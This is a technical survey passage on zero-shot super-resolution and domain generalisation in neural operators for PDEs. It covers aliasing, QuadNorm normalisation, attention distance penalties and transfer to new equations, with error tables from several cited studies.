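### Accuracy between the training points

Most neural operators can run on a finer grid than the one they were trained on, but they are not necessarily accurate there. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that in some cases no method can be accurate on the finer grid. The usual definition of grid independence and the stability bound of Mis and colleagues both concern how the input is sampled, so neither guarantees accuracy at new points if the training data contain no output values there.

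Their counterexample is the operator

$$(Gv)(y)=s(y)\int_0^1 x\,v(x)\,dx,$$

where s(y) is +1 or −1, chosen independently at every rational y. One example pair reveals all the signs on the training grid, so learning there is trivial. The signs between the training points remain unknown even with unlimited examples. For positive inputs bounded away from zero, the expected error on a finer grid therefore stays above a fixed positive number, whatever the method.

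A Fourier neural operator trained on 128 points had an error of 0.7% on that grid, 96% on 256 points and 123% on 512. The errors on the two finer grids are close to the 100% and 122% expected if the output had the right magnitude everywhere but a random sign at each new point. Predicting zero at the new points would give 71% and 87%.

Physical solutions don't behave like this. The random signs also occur only at rational positions, which have total length zero, so all the operators in this class have the same integral kernel up to a negligible set. Subedi and Tewari show that smoothness removes the problem. Suppose that both the true outputs and the network's outputs have slopes of at most c. In one dimension, with N training points, the mean squared error on any finer regular grid is then at most

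$$2\times(\text{error on the training grid})+\frac{8c^2}{N^2}.$$

The proof compares each new point with its nearest training point. For loads between −1 and 1, the string's slope is at most 1/2. A network that is exact at 64 training points therefore has a typical error of at most 0.022 on any finer grid. With 256 training points, this bound falls to 0.0055.

The assumption about the network is harder to check than the one about the string. The network's prediction can oscillate between training points and still have zero training error, so its slopes need a separate test.

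The true solution can also violate the smoothness condition. Without viscosity, Burgers' equation produces shocks, where the solution jumps. Subedi and Tewari trained a Fourier neural operator for this equation on a 128-point grid. Its error was 5.8% on that grid, 16.1% on 256 points and 20.5% on 512, and the largest errors were near the shock.

Xiao and colleagues found much smaller errors on a standard Burgers dataset with far finer grids. They trained four networks on 2,048 points and tested them on 8,192. The Fourier neural operator, Cao's Galerkin transformer and Transolver all had errors of about 0.12%, and Functional Attention had 0.11%. We cannot calculate how much error the change of grid added without the errors at 2,048 points, but the increase must be small in absolute terms.

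### Missing frequencies and aliasing

A grid with r points per unit length can represent waves with up to r/2 oscillations per unit length. Faster waves look like slower ones, an effect called aliasing. On 16 evenly spaced points, the load sin(20πx) has the same values as −sin(12πx), so a network that receives only these samples must predict the same sag for both. This hardly matters for the string, because both sags are below 0.001, but in a turbulent flow fine-scale motion can be an important part of the answer.

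In an attention layer, aliasing appears as an error in the integral. For example, the average of cos(32πx) over 16 evenly spaced points is 1, although its true average is 0. Quadrature weights do not help on a regular grid because they are all equal.

*The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of sampling and frequency separately in Fourier neural operators trained on Darcy, Burgers and turbulent Navier–Stokes data. The first test filtered the functions so that every grid could represent them, then changed only the number of points. The second fixed the grid and changed which frequencies the data contained. The networks failed both tests, predicting spurious high-frequency waves. When grid and frequencies changed together, the loss varied across test resolutions by a factor of 2 for Burgers and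 10 for Navier–Stokes.

The second failure is unsurprising, since the training data contain no information about the missing frequencies. The first is more surprising, because sampling the same function more finely should bring a neural operator closer to its continuum limit. It may have happened because Sakarvadia and colleagues let the networks keep Fourier modes up to the highest frequency of the training grid. Filtered data barely constrain the coefficients of the high modes, so training can leave them with almost any values. If so, this is the same identifiability problem that made some learned kernels inaccurate in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

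Berner and colleagues obtained a more favourable result on another Navier–Stokes task, predicting a fluid's rotation from the force that drives it. They trained the models on a 128 × 128 grid. A Fourier neural operator and OFormer, the softmax-free transformer of Li and colleagues, had about the same error on coarser and finer grids, although OFormer ran out of memory on the finest. A standard vision transformer and a convolutional network were accurate only near the training resolution, as expected from their fixed patches and filters.

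These results do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ. Transfer is much easier when a task's important frequencies already fit on the training grid. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not test transformers. Their finding about missing frequencies should apply to any network, but the explanation based on Fourier modes would not apply to attention between points.

Among the remedies tested, adding the governing equation to the training loss made the predictions worse. Networks that convert every input to a fixed resolution avoided the spurious waves but could not predict frequencies above that resolution. Training on a mixture of resolutions worked best. For Darcy, a mixture of mostly coarse examples used 96% less storage than a dataset of only fine examples, cut the training time from 20 minutes to 3, and gave competitive errors.

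However, that mixture included every resolution in the test, so the result does not show transfer to a new grid. When Sakarvadia and colleagues trained on only two resolutions, errors at the other two did not improve consistently. Similarly, Berner and colleagues' convolutional network did well on the three grids it was trained on, with 64, 128 and 256 points per side, but got worse at higher resolutions.

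### Normalisation layers that depend on the grid

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean from the hidden function, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuadNorm* that many networks compute this mean as a plain average over the grid points, so its value changes with the grid.

The sag x(1 − x)/2 has a true mean of 1/12, or 0.0833. On an evenly spaced grid that includes both ends of the string, the plain average is (1 − h)/12, where h is the spacing. This is 0.0806 for 32 points and 0.0830 for 256. The trapezoid rule gives the two end points half weight and yields (1 − h²)/12, which is 0.0832 for 32 points and 0.0833 for 256. QuadNorm uses these weights for both the mean and the standard deviation.

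The fix makes no difference on periodic grids, where all points have equal weight. It is also unnecessary for the layer normalisation common in language models, which rescales each token separately, whereas Kim and colleagues' LayerNorm averages over all channels and grid points.

Three networks were trained on the standard Darcy benchmark at 64 × 64 points and tested at up to 256 × 256. Each table cell gives the relative error on the training grid, then on the finest grid.

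| Network | No normalisation | LayerNorm | QuadNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 2.15%, 5.02% | 2.04%, 4.99% | 2.66%, 3.40% |
| Galerkin transformer | 6.00%, 7.46% | 4.93%, 6.43% | 5.13%, 5.54% |
| Transolver | 5.00%, 6.57% | 4.62%, 6.38% | 4.24%, 4.46% |

With QuadNorm, Transolver's error hardly depends on the grid. QuadNorm makes the Fourier neural operator and the Galerkin transformer somewhat less accurate on the training grid but more accurate on the fine one.

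Transolver's error still rises by 1.6 percentage points without normalisation, compared with 1.8 with LayerNorm and 0.2 with QuadNorm. Removing normalisation helps little, which suggests it is not the main cause of the problem. QuadNorm must therefore be compensating for errors that arise elsewhere, and Kim and colleagues describe an "overcompensation effect". These errors may come from the attention, since Transolver's slice tokens are also unweighted averages over the grid. Putting quadrature weights into the attention and the normalisation separately would test this.

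QuadNorm doesn't always help. For the Galerkin transformer on flow in a closed cavity, moving from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 points raised the error from 1.4% to 6.2% with QuadNorm and from 1.9% to 5.4% with LayerNorm. With a blend of 70% trapezoid weighting and 30% plain averaging, the error rose only from 1.3% to 2.9%.

### Larger domains

Refining a grid adds points between existing ones, while enlarging the domain adds points at distances absent from the training data. In softmax attention, enlarging the domain also changes the kernel between existing points, because the denominator is an integral over the whole domain.

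For example, suppose an attention head gives a score of 3 to a neighbourhood of length 0.2 around the query and 0 to everything else. On a domain of length 1, the neighbourhood gets 0.2e³/(0.2e³ + 0.8), or 83%, of the weight. On a domain of length 10 it gets 29%, although neither the neighbourhood nor its scores have changed.

In *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling*, Levin and Chandrasekaran (2026) compare inputs of different sizes through small random samples of them. If the samples are randomly drawn tokens, duplicating every token in an input doesn't affect the comparison. If the samples are instead made by assigning the tokens to random bins and summing each bin, appending zeros doesn't affect it. They prove that functions continuous under the chosen comparison carry over from small inputs to large ones, at explicit rates.

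Refining a grid is close to duplicating every token, which leaves the output of softmax attention unchanged. Extending a domain with empty space is close to appending zeros, which does affect the output. For example, with one channel and all matrices equal to 1, two tokens of value 1 give an output of 1, and appending two zeros lowers it to 0.73.

*Zero-shot generalization of transformer neural operators to larger domains* (2026) tested the problem of generalizing to larger domains and a solution. Its standard transformer uses rotary position embedding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions. The attention score then depends on the displacement x − y through sines and cosines. These functions are periodic, so a long distance can be encoded like a short one. With many frequencies, no distance repeats exactly, but the network still receives combinations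 of angles that did not occur in training.

Adding a distance penalty to the attention scores keeps the kernel around a point the same when the domain grows. The simplest penalty, −(x − y)²/(2λ²), multiplies the exponentiated score by a Gaussian of width λ, so distant points contribute almost nothing to the numerator or denominator of the softmax. The study recommends a λ of at most a third of the length of the training domain, because the Gaussian falls to about 1% of its peak at a distance of 3λ.

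The second design is the hyperbolic penalty

$$-\tfrac12\left(e^{(x-y)/\lambda_1}+e^{(y-x)/\lambda_2}\right),$$

whose two ranges can differ. This is useful for wind around buildings, where the upstream and downstream directions matter differently. Like the Gaussian, the hyperbolic penalty can be written as a dot product of a query and a key, so fast attention code can use both unchanged. The networks in the experiments also receive no absolute coordinates, since a coordinate beyond the training range would itself be unfamiliar.

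The two main tests are to predict the change over one time step for shallow-water waves in one dimension and for two reacting chemicals (the Gray–Scott equations) in two dimensions. Each training set had 800 simulations on a small domain. The table gives errors in the water's velocity and the first chemical's concentration on test domains up to ten times as long in each direction as the training domain.

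| Position terms | Same size | 3 times | 7 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, rotary only | 1.1% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| Water, with Gaussian penalty | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Water, with hyperbolic penalty | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Chemicals, rotary only | 31% | 347% | 436% | 386% |
| Chemicals, with Gaussian penalty | 28% | 26% | 67% | 119% |
| Chemicals, with hyperbolic penalty | 29% | 26% | 27% | 27% |

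Adding the hyperbolic penalty removes the loss entirely, so the unmodified network fails because of the form of its kernel. The errors for the chemicals are high even on the training domain, partly because the changes being predicted are small.

The Gaussian penalty fails on the largest domains because of how it is implemented. The code computes (x − y)² as x² − 2xy + y² in a 16-bit number format that stores about two significant digits. At x = 25λ, the term x²/λ² is 625, and the format can only store multiples of 4 near that value, while the result left after the terms cancel is often about 1. A test on a small domain confirmed this cause. Shifting its coordinates by 25λ made the predictions much worse in 16-bit arithmetic, but they stayed accurate in 32-bit.

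The water test is also easier than it looks. In water 1 metre deep, waves travel at about 3 metres per second, so they cover about 1 metre of a 100-metre training domain in the 0.3 seconds between saved states. The correct answer at a point therefore depends on its immediate surroundings, and a local kernel covers all the information needed.

A steady state is harder, because each point can depend on the whole domain. In the study's third test, models predicted steady wind around randomly placed buildings. When the built-up area was made five times as wide and five times as long, the velocity error among the buildings rose from 4.9% to 33.0% with rotary embedding alone and from 4.5% to 16.7% with the hyperbolic penalty. The study attributes the remaining increase to flow patterns that occur only in larger built-up areas, so they are absent from the training data and no positional term can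 supply them.

The local approach fails on much longer strings. Under the load f = 1, a string of length L sags by L²/8 in the middle, which is 0.125 for length 1 and 12.5 for length 10. A kernel limited to distances seen on the unit string would predict about the same sag in the middle of both, roughly a hundredth of the correct value for the longer one. The study acknowledges that its method cannot capture dependence over distances longer than the training domain, and suggests fine-tuning on a few large cases instead.

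### New conditions and new equations

The mildest change of physics is to change a parameter within one equation. Xiao and colleagues tested this on simulated air flow around wing sections, with Reynolds numbers (which measure how strong inertia is relative to friction) or angles between wing and wind that did not occur in training. The table gives relative errors in the predicted lift.

| Network | Uses attention | New Reynolds numbers | New angles |
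|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | No | 62.1% | 41.3% |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | No | 43.3% | 25.4% |
| GINO (graph-based neural operator) | No | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Galerkin transformer | Yes | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| GNOT | Yes | 32.7% | 35.0% |
| Transolver | Yes | 32.2% | 22.8% |
| Functional Attention | Yes | 23.4% | 13.3% |

The best results come from networks with attention, but the Galerkin transformer does worse than both graph-based networks on both tests, and GNOT does worse than both on new angles. The networks also differ in many ways besides attention. An attention-free version of Transolver would be a better control, because removing attention mattered little in Wen and Mishra's ablations.

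All of these errors are large for engineering purposes, but the predicted rankings of designs are much more accurate. For Transolver, the rank correlation between predicted and true lift was 98.7% for new Reynolds numbers and 99.0% for new angles. A designer could use it to choose between wings but not to calculate the lift of one. To know how much accuracy each network lost, we would also need its error on conditions similar to those in training.

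A different equation raises a more basic problem, because it may be impossible to tell from the input which equation applies. Suppose the string rests on an elastic support, so that −u'' + 10u = f. Under the load f = 1, it sags 0.061 in the middle, compared with 0.125 without the support. A network that receives only f must give the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least 0.032 in one case or the other. This is true of any architecture, whether or not it uses attention.

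The network therefore needs another source of information about the equation, such as coefficients, earlier states of the system or example pairs of functions in its input. The training data also have to be varied enough. NAO had the same architecture when it failed on the unseen Gaussian kernel and when it succeeded, so the failure came from the training data rather than from the form of attention.

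Developers of large pretrained transformers for physics, such as Poseidon and Walrus, train on simulations of many systems and then usually fine-tune on each new system. Fine-tuning supplies the missing information about the equation by changing the model's parameters. The error after fine-tuning therefore measures how much pretraining reduces the need for new data, which is different from zero-shot transfer.

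Three comparisons would separate the possible causes of a good score. The error before fine-tuning measures what transfers directly. Comparing the fine-tuned network with the same network trained from scratch on the new data measures what pretraining adds. Comparing it with a non-attention network that had the same pretraining and fine-tuning shows whether attention is responsible. Without the last comparison, a large model's success on a new equation could come from its size and varied training data, which a Fourier neural operator could also have.
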